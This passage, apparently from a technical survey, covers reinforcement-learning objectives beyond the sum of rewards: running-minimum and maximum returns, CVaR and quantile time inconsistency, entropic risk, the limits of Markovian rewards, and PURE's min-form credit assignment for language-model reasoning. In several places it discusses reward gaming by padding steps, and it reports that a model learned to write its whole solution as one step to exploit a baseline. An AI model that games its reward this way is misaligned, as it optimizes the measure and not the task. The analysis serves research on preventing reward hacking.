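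Nägele and colleagues report that Cui and Yu's method chooses $a_0$ and gets −0.5. This seems a little unfair, because the action values they print, 0 for $a_0$ and −0.2 for $a_1$, fit a calculation in which the end of the episode has a value of 0, so no minimum can exceed 0. With an end value of $+\infty$, the action values are 0 and 0.7, and the method chooses $a_1$ and gets −0.2. This is 0.05 below the optimal return, rather than 0.35. The method also overestimates this policy's return, predicting −0.15 instead of −0.2.

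A language model that reasons without tools is an intermediate case. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. The state includes all the earlier steps, though not their scores. The only randomness comes from the model's sampling, but this can still cause the averaging error in an estimate of the policy's average future minimum. Tool results can add randomness from outside the model.

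### Carrying the running minimum

Nägele and colleagues fix both problems by adding the running minimum $h$ to the state and changing the rewards:

1. After the first action, pay the agent its reward $r_1$ and set $h = r_1$.
2. At every later step, when the original reward is $r$, pay $\min(0, r - h)$ instead.
3. Replace $h$ with $\min(h, r)$ and show the agent the new $h$ before its next action.

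The agent then maximizes the ordinary sum of these payments. To prove that the sum equals the minimum, note that

$$\min(0, r - h) = \min(h, r) - h$$

Both sides are 0 if $r \ge h$ and $r - h$ otherwise. Each payment is thus the change in the running minimum. If $h_t$ is the running minimum after $t$ rewards, the payments add up to

$$r_1 + \sum_{t=2}^{T} (h_t - h_{t-1}) = h_T = \min(r_1, \dots, r_T)$$

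because $h_1 = r_1$ and all the intermediate terms cancel. The payments are a telescoping reward.

The robot's direct route has rewards of 4, −1 and 5. Its modified rewards are 4, −5 and 0, which add up to the minimum, −1. If a step scored 0.6 appears twenty times, the first copy gets a modified reward of 0.6 and the other nineteen get 0. No modified reward after the first is positive, so the agent can't increase its return by adding or repeating steps.

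In the two-step example, after a first reward of 1, $a_0$ gives −1 and $a_1$ gives 0 or −3, with an average of −0.3. After a first reward of −1, $a_0$ gives 0 and $a_1$ averages −0.1. The agent now sees the first reward before acting, so it picks $a_1$ in the first case and $a_0$ in the second. The first reward averages 0 and the second averages 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.15, so the expected total is −0.15, which is optimal.

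Theorem 1 of the paper covers any function $f$ of the rewards. Each payment is the change that the new reward makes to $f$, and $h$ holds whatever information about past rewards this calculation needs. For every policy $\pi$ that acts on the original state and $h$, the expected sum of the payments equals the expected value of $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \text{payment}_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[f(r_1, \dots, r_T)\right]$$

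The theorem still holds when outcomes are random, because the two sides are equal in every episode and therefore on average. It applies to every policy, not only the best one, so the usual guarantees carry over, including the convergence of Q-learning and the policy-gradient formula, and a developer can leave the learning algorithm unchanged.

The cancellation depends on every adjusted reward counting equally. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's adjusted rewards give 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 instead of −1. If a response has ten padding steps scored 0.5 and then an error scored −0.8, the adjusted rewards are 0.5, nine zeros and −1.3. Their discounted sum is about 0.05, even though the minimum is −0.8. Nägele and colleagues prove the theorem for undiscounted episodes and call the extension to discounting straightforward. But a developer who runs these adjusted rewards through a program with its usual discount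 factor rewards padding again.

For any $f$, the agent could store all its past rewards, but then the state would grow with every step. The added state can stay a constant size if a fixed number of values, updated one reward at a time, is enough to compute $f$. Nägele and colleagues formalize this condition and show that it is necessary and sufficient.

| Return | What the state must add |
|---|---|
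| Minimum | Lowest reward so far |
| Product | Product so far |
| Mean | Sum and number of rewards |
| Sharpe ratio (mean divided by standard deviation) | Mean, mean of the squares, and number of rewards |
| Median | In general, all the rewards |

Tang and colleagues point out that no method with bounded memory can compute an exact median in a single pass. This matters less if the rewards take only a few values. With scores from 1 to 5, for example, five counters would be enough.

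In a simulated moon landing, Nägele and colleagues kept the usual sum of rewards but subtracted a penalty for the highest speed reached. Across a range of penalty weights, their agents found better compromises between speed and landing performance than agents penalized for squared speed at every step. The method also did slightly better than Cui and Yu's in a deterministic test.

Its rewards can be sparse, though. In tasks that rewarded the agent only for reaching a new best result, Nägele and colleagues saw slow early learning when episodes lasted many hundreds of steps, possibly because the agent received almost no reward at first. The running minimum probably has a similar problem, since after one terrible step the agent receives 0 at every later step unless it does something even worse.

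### An early error with the maximum

Researchers first made the averaging mistake with the maximum. In 2006, Quah and Quek adapted Q-learning to maximize an episode's highest reward by replacing the sum in the update with a maximum. Tang and colleagues explain that this swapped the expectation and the maximum, so the algorithm effectively looked for the highest expected reward instead of the expected value of the episode's highest reward.

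Suppose an agent earns 1 now and then 0 or 2 with equal probability. The highest reward is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so its expected value is 1.5, but the highest of the expected rewards is only 1. Using the second value in place of the first makes the agent undervalue long shots, which is the reverse of the error for the minimum. This is a serious flaw in drug discovery, where a long shot may be what the designer wants.

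According to Nägele and colleagues, Gottipati and colleagues applied the same algorithm to generating molecules in 2020 and proved that it converges. But Cui and Yu showed that the method is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only in a deterministic process.

*To the Max* (2024) corrected this by adding information about past rewards to the state, which lets the method handle chance. It adapts two standard learning algorithms to the maximum, and both beat their ordinary versions in several tasks where the agent had to reach a goal. Nägele and colleagues' construction gives an effectively equivalent method by replacing each reward $r$ with $\max(0, r - h)$, where $h$ is the highest reward so far. Because this changes the rewards instead of the algorithm, existing software can run it.

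### Loops and the safety Bellman equation

Even without chance, the minimum equation can have too many solutions. Suppose an action earns 1 and returns the agent to the same state, forever. The equation for this state is

$$V = \min(1, V)$$

which holds for every $V$ up to 1. The correct value is 1, but an algorithm that starts with a guess of 0 will stay at 0.

Cui and Yu's discount leaves only one solution, which a designer would not want. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation becomes $V = \min(1, 0.9V)$, which holds only for $V = 0$. This is the correct discounted minimum, because the discounted rewards 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on approach 0. As a result, the agent would end the episode for a reward of 0.5 if it could, even though every reward in the loop is 1.

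A better form of discounting comes from *Hamilton-Jacobi* methods in control theory, which work out whether a system can reach a target or stay out of danger. These methods give each state a safety margin $q(s)$, which is positive outside the danger zone and 0 or negative inside it. The value of a state is the lowest margin along the best path, so a positive value means that the agent can stay safe forever. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, describe a discounted equation for reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. Without the goal, it becomes the discounted *safety Bellman equation*:

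$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,q(s) + \gamma \min\big(q(s), \max_a V(s')\big)$$

The discount now pulls the value toward the current margin instead of toward 0. For a loop with a margin of 1, any solution of 1 or less must satisfy $V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V$, which gives $V = 1$. No solution can be above 1, because the right-hand side would then equal 1. The correct value is therefore the only solution. At least the uniqueness carries over to more complicated processes, because the new term doesn't depend on $V$ and every update still shrinks the gap between two guesses by the factor $\gamma$.

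The value isn't always exact, however. Take a vehicle that can't avoid a collision three moves ahead, with margins of 3, 3, 2 and then −1 forever. The true value of every state on this path is −1. The discounted values are:

| Margin | Value at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003 | −0.89 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.93 |
| 2 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first state has a slightly positive value and so looks safe, although a collision is certain. The discounted value approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and Sharpless and colleagues cite this result for the equation with a goal. $\gamma$ therefore determines how far ahead the agent recognizes an unavoidable failure.

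These equations assume a deterministic process, where an agent optimizing a single minimum or maximum needs no memory. Sharpless and colleagues show that the agent can need memory when a return combines two such quantities. If an agent must visit two goals on opposite sides of a state, a deterministic policy without memory always turns the same way there and reaches only one of them. Sharpless and colleagues therefore extend the state with the best reward so far for each goal. For a task that combines reaching a goal with avoiding hazards forever, they extend it with the best reward and the worst penalty so far.

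### Recursive reward aggregation

Tang and colleagues take a different approach and try to avoid changing either the state or the rewards. In their *recursive reward aggregation*, the designer chooses a summary of the rewards still to come, a rule for updating that summary with one more reward, and a function that turns it into a return. For the mean, the summary is the number of rewards and their sum. The rule adds 1 to the number and the new reward to the sum, and the final function divides the sum by the number. If $\tau(s)$ is the summary from state $s$ onward and $\triangleright$ is the update rule, a deterministic policy satisfies

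$$\tau(s) = r(s) \triangleright \tau(s')$$

This equation correctly evaluates a given policy for any return of this form. Tang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if the rule shrinks the distance between any two summaries by at least a constant factor. The discounted minimum meets this condition, but the plain minimum doesn't, as the loop shows.

Finding the best policy is harder. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state. In a deterministic process, such a policy exists for the minimum but may not exist for the mean. Suppose an agent earns 0 and then chooses between a single step worth 1 and ten steps worth 0.9 each. From the choice onward, the single step has the higher mean, 1 against 0.9. With the initial 0 included, the means are 0.5 and 0.82, so the ten steps are better. No policy is best from both states, and working backward would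 pick the single step. To get the best mean from the start, the agent needs the sum and number of its past rewards.

In a moon-landing simulation, Tang and colleagues found that agents trained to maximize the minimum reward descended cautiously and avoided sudden changes of thrust. Agents trained to maximize the sum of rewards minus their variance stayed in the air until the episode ended, because both a good landing and a crash would have given an extreme reward.

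On a stock portfolio task, their method reached an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12 on test data, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' construction. The standard deviations over five random seeds were 0.92 and 0.79, so the difference is weak evidence that leaving the state unmodified works better in practice.

When outcomes are random, Tang and colleagues replace the summary with its whole probability distribution. If the future minimum is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the agent keeps both values and takes the minimum of each with the current reward of 1. This gives 0 or 1, with the correct average of 0.5. For a fixed policy, this method gives the right expected minimum without adding $h$ to the state. Tang and colleagues leave open whether the updates converge when outcomes are random.

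An agent can know the distribution and still make the wrong choice. In a version of Nägele and colleagues' example where the first reward is always −1, $a_1$ has the higher expected future minimum in the second state, 0.7 against 0, so an agent that compares those averages picks it. But $a_0$ gives the better return, −1 against −1.1. In the original example, no policy without memory can do better than −0.2, however accurately the agent estimates the distributions.

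Tang and colleagues reply that the minimum of the expected rewards is a valid objective and that the choice depends on the application. It is reasonable for some applications but poor for preventing reward exploitation. Action $a_1$ has an expected reward of 0.7, so the minimum is taken over 0.7 rather than the −2 that the action yields one time in ten.

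## Quantile and CVaR returns and why they are inconsistent over time

An agent that maximizes its expected minimum reward avoids bad steps on average, but it may still accept a small chance of disaster. To guard against this, a designer can replace the average over episodes with a risk measure, such as a quantile or CVaR. But an agent with such an objective may make a plan and then have reason to abandon it halfway. Its best action can depend on past rewards, as with the minimum, and even on events that could have happened but didn't.

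### Four risk measures

Suppose an episode's return $G$ is 0 with probability 0.2, 5 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.5. Its mean is 6.5.

The *quantile* at level $\alpha$, known in finance as *value at risk* (VaR), is the smallest number $x$ for which $P(G \le x) \ge \alpha$. At level 0.3 it is 5, because only a fifth of episodes have a return of 0. The quantile does not depend on how bad the returns below it are, so it would still be 5 if the 0 became −1,000.

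CVaR at level 0.3 is the mean of the worst 30% of episodes. These are all the episodes with a return of 0 and a third of those with a return of 5, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.3 = 1.67. If the 0 became −1,000, it would fall to −665. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give an equivalent formula with an adjustable target $z$:

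$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \left( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(z - G, 0)\right] \right)$$

The expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of the target.

*Entropic risk* weights every return exponentially, so that low returns count for more:

$$\rho_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right]$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 the measure approaches the mean. With $\beta = 0.5$, the entropic risk of the example is 2.96.

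A *nested* risk measure applies a measure such as CVaR at every step, working backward through the episode. The value of an action is the CVaR of the sum of the next reward and the next state's value. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) divides the literature into papers that apply risk measures recursively and papers that apply them once to the total. The theory is rather different for the two because only the recursive version has a Bellman equation from the start.

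### Quantiles over episodes and over steps

A quantile over episodes and a quantile over the steps of one episode can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose each policy takes ten steps per episode.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | Eight 1s and two 0s in every episode | Ten 0.7s in 85% of episodes, ten 0.1s in the other 15% |
| 0.1-quantile of the sum, over episodes | 8 | 1 |
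| 0.1-quantile of the steps, averaged over episodes | 0 | 0.61 |

Policy X has weak steps but no bad episodes, while Policy Y has even steps but some bad episodes.

A risk measure over episodes does nothing against padding, because a model that pads every episode raises its worst sums along with the rest.

A quantile over steps does better, but whichever quantile is used, a policy can hide a fixed number of bad steps by diluting them with enough good ones. Suppose a response has one wrong step scored −0.8 and nine padding steps scored 0.5. The wrong step makes up 10% of the response, so the 0.1-quantile is −0.8. Adding a tenth padding step brings the wrong step's share below 10%, and the quantile jumps to 0.5, while the minimum stays at −0.8.

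### An agent that abandons its plan

With probability 0.5, an episode ends immediately with a return of 10. Otherwise the agent chooses between a guaranteed return of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 with probability 0.4 or 5 with probability 0.6. If it plans to gamble, its return has the distribution used above. The table compares the two options when evaluated at the start of the episode and again at the choice, with quantile and CVaR at level 0.3.

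| Measure | Start: gamble | Start: sure 1 | Choice: gamble | Choice: sure 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Quantile | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR | 1.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 2.96 | 2.36 | 1.60 | 1 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Nested CVaR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the quantile and CVaR, the agent should plan to gamble, but when it reaches the choice, the sure 1 looks better. This reversal is called *time inconsistency*. The only thing that happened in between is that the agent missed the 10, which it knew might happen.

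The reversal comes from applying the 0.3 level twice, once at the start and once at the choice. Only half of all episodes reach the choice, and these include the worst 30% of all episodes, which therefore make up 60% of the episodes that reach it. An agent that recomputes its CVaR at the choice considers only the worst 30% of the episodes that reach it, or 15% of all episodes, so it is more cautious than the designer asked.

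Ordinary dynamic programming fails in the same way. It works backward, so it settles the choice first and selects the sure 1. The resulting 0.3-quantile is 1, although 5 was achievable.

The nested measure avoids the reversal because it uses the recomputed values as its definition, but this makes it a different objective. In the example, it ranks the plan with a CVaR of 1 above the plan with a CVaR of 1.67. It can also become extremely cautious in long episodes. Suppose a disaster happens only if ten independent steps all go wrong, each with probability 0.3. The probability of disaster is about 1 in 170,000, but nested CVaR at level 0.3 gives the same value as if the disaster were certain, because the worst 30% of outcomes at every step is exactly the branch where that step goes wrong.

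### Carrying the accumulated reward

The agent can still optimize the original CVaR objective if it remembers more than the current state. Bäuerle and Ott published such a method in 2011, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a wider range of objectives.

The method starts from the formula with the target $z$. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall, and an average causes no time inconsistency. The designer finds the best policy for each target, then picks the target for which the formula gives the highest value. For the example:

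| Target | Shortfall at the choice: gamble | Shortfall at the choice: sure 1 | Better action | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | Sure 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Gamble | 1.67 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | Gamble | −1.67 |

The best target is 5, which gives a value of 1.67, the correct CVaR. The agent still has this target when it reaches the choice, so it still prefers the gamble.

The agent also needs to know how much reward it already has. If it had already earned 4, it should take the sure 1 to reach exactly 5, because the gamble would leave it 1 short with probability 0.4. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore add a *stock* to the state, which without discounting is the accumulated reward minus the target. Searching a grid of targets is enough to find a policy close to the best one, but the designer has to choose the grid's range. They trained a single agent to play the Atari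 game Pong and could make it aim for different final scores by changing its initial stock.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive a Bellman equation for any function $W$ of the total reward. With accumulated reward $c$, $t$ steps left and no discounting, it is

$$V(s, c, t) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(s', c + r, t - 1)\right], \qquad V(s, c, 0) = W(c)$$

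The agent receives no reward until the end of the episode, when it receives $W(c)$. The accumulated reward can take many values, so Peng and colleagues round it to a grid and prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal if $W$ is smooth.

The same construction should work for the CVaR of a minimum return. The agent would store its running minimum reward as $c$ and update it to $\min(c, r)$ instead of $c + r$. The designer could then penalize both bad steps within an episode and bad episodes.

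Bäuerle and Glauner extend the two-stage method to *spectral* risk measures, which are mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, such as the worst 10% and the worst 50%. The search is harder because it is over functions instead of a single target, but they show how to approximate it with a finite number of parameters.

### Carrying the remaining risk level

Another approach is to tell the agent which risk level applies from now on. In the example, the right level when the agent chooses is 0.6 rather than 0.3. At 0.6, the gamble has a CVaR of 1.67 and a quantile of 5, so the agent keeps to its plan.

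Storing the risk level looked more practical than storing the accumulated reward, because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. Researchers also hoped that a single computation would give the best policy for every starting risk level. Chow and colleagues proposed such an algorithm for CVaR in 2015, and many later papers built on it.

The algorithm treats CVaR as a game against an adversary. The adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, and CVaR is the lowest mean it can reach. In the example, it raises the probability of 0 from 0.2 to 0.67 and puts the remaining 0.33 on 5, for a mean of 1.67. At each step, the adversary reweights the possible next states, and a state whose probability it multiplies by $k$ gets the risk level $k\alpha$. In the example, the adversary doubles the probability of reaching the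 choice from 0.5 to 1, so the risk level there rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

This decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent pick its best action at each risk level, but Hau and colleagues showed that this step is wrong. In their counterexample, the risk level is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 or 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always gives a reward of 10.

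If the agent commits to the gamble, the worst half of its episodes has a mean of (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. If it commits to the sure 0, the mean is 0. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

The error comes from the order of moves. A real agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then chooses the worst reweighting. The algorithm instead lets the agent respond to the reweighting. The agent chooses the sure 0 when the adversary puts little weight on the first state, and the gamble when it puts a lot of weight there. The adversary's best choice is a weight of 0.6, where both actions are worth 0 and the second state contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4. No actual policy can switch actions in this way, and using a finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix the error.

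Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, attribute the failure to contradictory risk levels. In their example, the risk level starts at 0.5 and is still 0.5 when the algorithm's policy reaches a certain state and chooses an action. But with that action, the worst half of episodes are exactly those that pass through the state, so the level there should be 1. At level 1 the policy would choose a different action. No level is consistent with both the policy and its true CVaR, so the algorithm overestimates the return.

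Godbout and Durand also show that a single policy cannot always be optimal for every starting level. In the same example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same remaining level, 0.5, but each needs a different action there. Any algorithm that chooses actions from the state and risk level alone would therefore fail for some of these starting levels, at least if it is limited to the deterministic policies they consider. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

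Hau and colleagues examined two other decompositions, both published in 2022. Ni and Lai's is for *entropic value at risk*, a measure that optimizes over the parameter $\beta$ of an entropic formula, and Li and colleagues' is for quantiles.

| Measure | Decomposition | Evaluating a fixed policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Chow and colleagues | Correct | Can fail |
| Entropic value at risk | Ni and Lai | Can fail | Can fail |
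| Quantile | Li and colleagues | Correct after a repair | Correct after a repair |

The quantile decomposition still holds because it has no adversary. The agent divides its risk level among the possible next states to make the lowest of their quantiles as high as possible. It maximizes over both this division and its actions, and the order of two maximizations makes no difference. In the example, the agent assigns level 0.6 to the choice and 0 to the branch that pays 10, which gives min(5, 10) = 5. The repair concerns quantiles that are not unique. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a valid median, and Li and colleagues' equation for the lower end of that range needs a strict inequality instead of a weak one.

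According to Hau and colleagues, the error in the CVaR method affected a good deal of later work, including a faster version of the algorithm, an extension to uncertain environments and an application to automated driving. Their results don't affect methods that store the accumulated reward. Those methods need more computation, but they are the safer choice for CVaR.

### Why entropic risk is an exception

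In the table above, an agent using entropic risk never reverses its plan when it reaches the choice. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gambles both in the plan and at the choice, and with $\beta = 1$ it takes the sure 1 both times. Its preference changes at the same $\beta$, about 0.9, both when planning and when choosing.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a measure must have two properties before dynamic programming can optimize it exactly:

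- *Independence*: if the agent prefers one distribution of returns to another, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third distribution.
- *Translation*: adding the same amount to every return doesn't reverse a preference.

Quantiles and CVaR have the translation property but lack independence. In the example, the sure 1 ranks above the gamble, but below it once each is mixed with an equal chance of 10.

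The average shortfall from a fixed target has independence because it is an ordinary expectation. It lacks the translation property, since an agent with a target of 5 prefers the gamble when it has nothing and the sure 1 when it already has 4. Bäuerle and Ott's method in effect gains independence but loses the translation property, and it compensates for that loss by including the accumulated reward in the state.

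Entropic risk has both properties. Past reward $c$ only multiplies the expectation by a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta(c + X)}\right] = e^{-\beta c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta X}\right]$$

The factor $e^{-\beta c}$ is the same for every option, so it cannot change which one is best. If the reward for an action is fixed, the Bellman equation is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}\right]$$

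This makes the nested and whole-return versions of entropic risk identical. Marthe and colleagues prove that, among measures that vary continuously with the distribution of returns, only the mean and entropic risk (or measures that rank policies identically) have this property, even if the agent stores the full distribution. Storing the distribution does help with evaluating a fixed policy. If the agent keeps $N$ quantiles for each state, the error in the policy's CVaR is at most $H^2\Delta / (2N\alpha)$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\Delta$ is the range of the reward at each step.

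The theorem behind this exception covers only episodes of fixed length without discounting. With a discount factor, the agent has to change $\beta$ from step to step, so its policy depends on the time as well as the state. $\beta$ is also harder to interpret than a quantile or CVaR level. A designer can decide to care about the worst 5% of episodes, but has no equally natural way to choose $\beta$.

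### What a Markovian reward cannot express

Many goals cannot be expressed as a sum of step rewards under the standard assumption that rewards are *Markovian*, meaning that they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A designer therefore cannot always avoid these problems by keeping the sum and writing better step rewards, although the reward hypothesis suggests that this should always be possible.

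*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each, it shows that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express. In one example, there are two states with the same two actions, and the agent should choose different actions in the two states. Two policies do this. Any reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so the policies that choose the same action in both states are optimal too.

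Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no Markovian reward that could express them. They also give an efficient algorithm that, for a known environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

Skalse and Abate address risk directly in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Economists usually model caution by applying a curved function to the payoff, so that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the second return must equal the first multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Neither constant changes the agent's attitude to risk, and the second return can't be a curved function of the first. This rules out the exponential,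 quadratic, logarithmic and power functions that economists commonly use.

The result for exponential functions does not conflict with the Bellman equation for entropic risk, because that equation changes how the agent combines rewards without changing the rewards themselves. An agent that maximizes a sum of Markovian rewards cannot, in general, reproduce this way of combining them.

The example also shows that no single Markovian reward can express CVaR or quantile objectives across environments. Suppose that in one environment the agent always faces the choice between the sure 1 and the gamble, and in another it faces that choice only half the time and otherwise gets 10. At level 0.3, CVaR and the quantile require the sure 1 in the first environment and the gamble in the second. A Markovian reward assigns the same value to the same transition in both, so it favors the same action in both.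 A designer who knew the environment could write a suitable reward for either one. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

These results hold the state fixed, so they don't contradict the methods that augment it. Suppose the designer gives the agent a new reward equal to each reduction in its shortfall from a target of 5. If the agent has accumulated none of the original reward, the gamble gives a new reward of 3 on average and the sure 1 gives 1. If it has accumulated 4, the gamble gives 0.6 on average and the sure 1 still gives 1. The new reward for the gamble depends on the accumulated original reward, so it is Markovian only if the state includes that total. The new rewards telescope, like those for the running minimum, and Ávila Pires and colleagues give a general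 version of this construction.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception that works for the same reason. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines all past rewards and a designer can transform the return in any way. They don't consider this a practical solution, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would not carry over to other environments.

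*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues) compares 17 ways to specify an objective, including Markovian rewards, functions of the return and rewards with a small built-in memory. A designer who can apply any function to the return can express as much as one who assigns an arbitrary number to every trajectory, and so can express the minimum return. The proof gives each trajectory a unique return and then uses the function as a lookup table, so this construction doesn't help in training. CVaR needs a more expressive class because it depends on the whole distribution of trajectories. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive options are all intractable to optimize in general.

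## From the minimum objective to a training signal for language models

A policy-gradient method doesn't need a Bellman equation, but it needs a number for every token to determine how much training raises or lowers that token's probability. The simplest choice is to give every token the lowest step score of the response. PURE is instead designed to concentrate the credit on the steps that matter. Its objective is the expected minimum, but the numbers it assigns to individual steps don't always follow the gradient of that objective. When the scores are positive, these numbers can favor the worse of two steps.

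### How PURE assigns credit

PURE is meant to end the mismatch between ranking finished responses by their lowest step score and training on the sum of the step scores. Researchers also rank responses by the product of these scores. In a blog post about PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) rejected the product for training because it can't handle negative scores and approaches 0 when a response has many steps.

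Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the step scores and let $w$ be the step with the lowest one. Cheng and colleagues reason that step $w$ alone determines the value of the response. The steps before it led the model to write it, and the steps after it contribute nothing. They therefore define the return of step $t$ as

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

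Every step up to and including the worst one thus gets the lowest score of the whole response.

Training software normally computes returns by adding up rewards. To avoid rewriting it, Cheng and colleagues change the rewards so that ordinary addition gives roughly the right return. They multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r^*_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

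This is a *softmin*, and $T$ is its temperature. As $T$ approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and all the others approach 0. In this limit, without discounting, the transformed rewards from step $t$ onward add up to $G_t$. Cheng and colleagues use $T = 0.1$ in training.

For a response with three steps scored 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the calculation is as follows.

| Step | Score | $e^{-r/0.1}$ | Weight | Transformed reward | Sum from here on | $G_t$ |
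|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.002 | −0.183 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 7.389 | 0.946 | −0.189 | −0.185 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

The approximation gets rougher when the scores are close together. The model card for PURE's reward model, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), prints the scores of a four-step solution to a word problem about plastic flamingos: 0.80, 0.19, −0.06 and 0.08. The minimum is −0.06, but the transformed rewards add up to only −0.02. (The solution first goes wrong in the second step, which miscounts the pink flamingos, so the PRM's lowest score comes one step late.)

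A softmin is a weighted average, so adding good steps can also dilute a bad one. If a response has one step scored −0.1 and ten scored 0.1, its transformed rewards add up to 0.015. Dilution hardly matters when the bad step scores far below the others. With an error scored −0.8 and padding steps scored 0.5, a model would need about 700,000 padding steps to bring the total up to 0.

A lower temperature tightens the approximation, but it didn't help in the one comparison that Cheng and colleagues report. They trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B at temperatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and got average accuracies of 42.8%, 45.6% and 42.8% on five mathematics benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because most of the gap between 0.01 and 0.1 comes from two more correct answers on each of two small competition sets. The results for 0.1 are also identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for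 a different training setup, so one of the two labels may be wrong.

PURE places each transformed reward on the last token of its step and 0 on every other token. A double line break separates one step from the next. The return of a token is the sum of all rewards from that token on, so all tokens in a step share the same return.

The last ingredient is a leave-one-out baseline. The model writes $K$ responses to each problem, and the baseline for response $i$ comes from the other $K - 1$:

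$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l} G_{k,l}$$

Here $G_{k,l}$ is the return at token $l$ of response $k$, and $N$ is the maximum length of a response. The advantage of each token in response $i$ is its return minus $b_i$. If the problem also has a verifiable reward, PURE adds that reward's leave-one-out advantage to every token's advantage.

Cheng and colleagues use $K = 8$ and $N = 8{,}192$. They divide by $N$ instead of the actual length to avoid a bias toward certain lengths, but this also makes the baseline small. If the other responses are 500 tokens long and have a return of −0.5 at every token, the baseline is only −0.03. They also tried subtracting the other responses' average reward per step at every step. When that average is positive, each extra step means another subtraction of the same amount, and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

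### The exact gradient of the expected minimum

The policy-gradient formula gives a way to check PURE's returns. If $M$ is the lowest score in the response, $a_t$ is the text of step $t$ and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the earlier steps, the gradient of the expected minimum is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (M - b_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The baseline $b_t$ can differ from step to step, as long as it depends only on what came before step $t$. The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages 0 over them. Multiplying it by a number fixed before step $t$ leaves that average at 0.

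The running minimum before step $t$, $h = \min(r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$, is such a number. Let $F_t = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n)$ be the lowest score still to come. Then $M = \min(h, F_t)$, and subtracting $h$ gives

$$M - h = \min(0,\, F_t - h)$$

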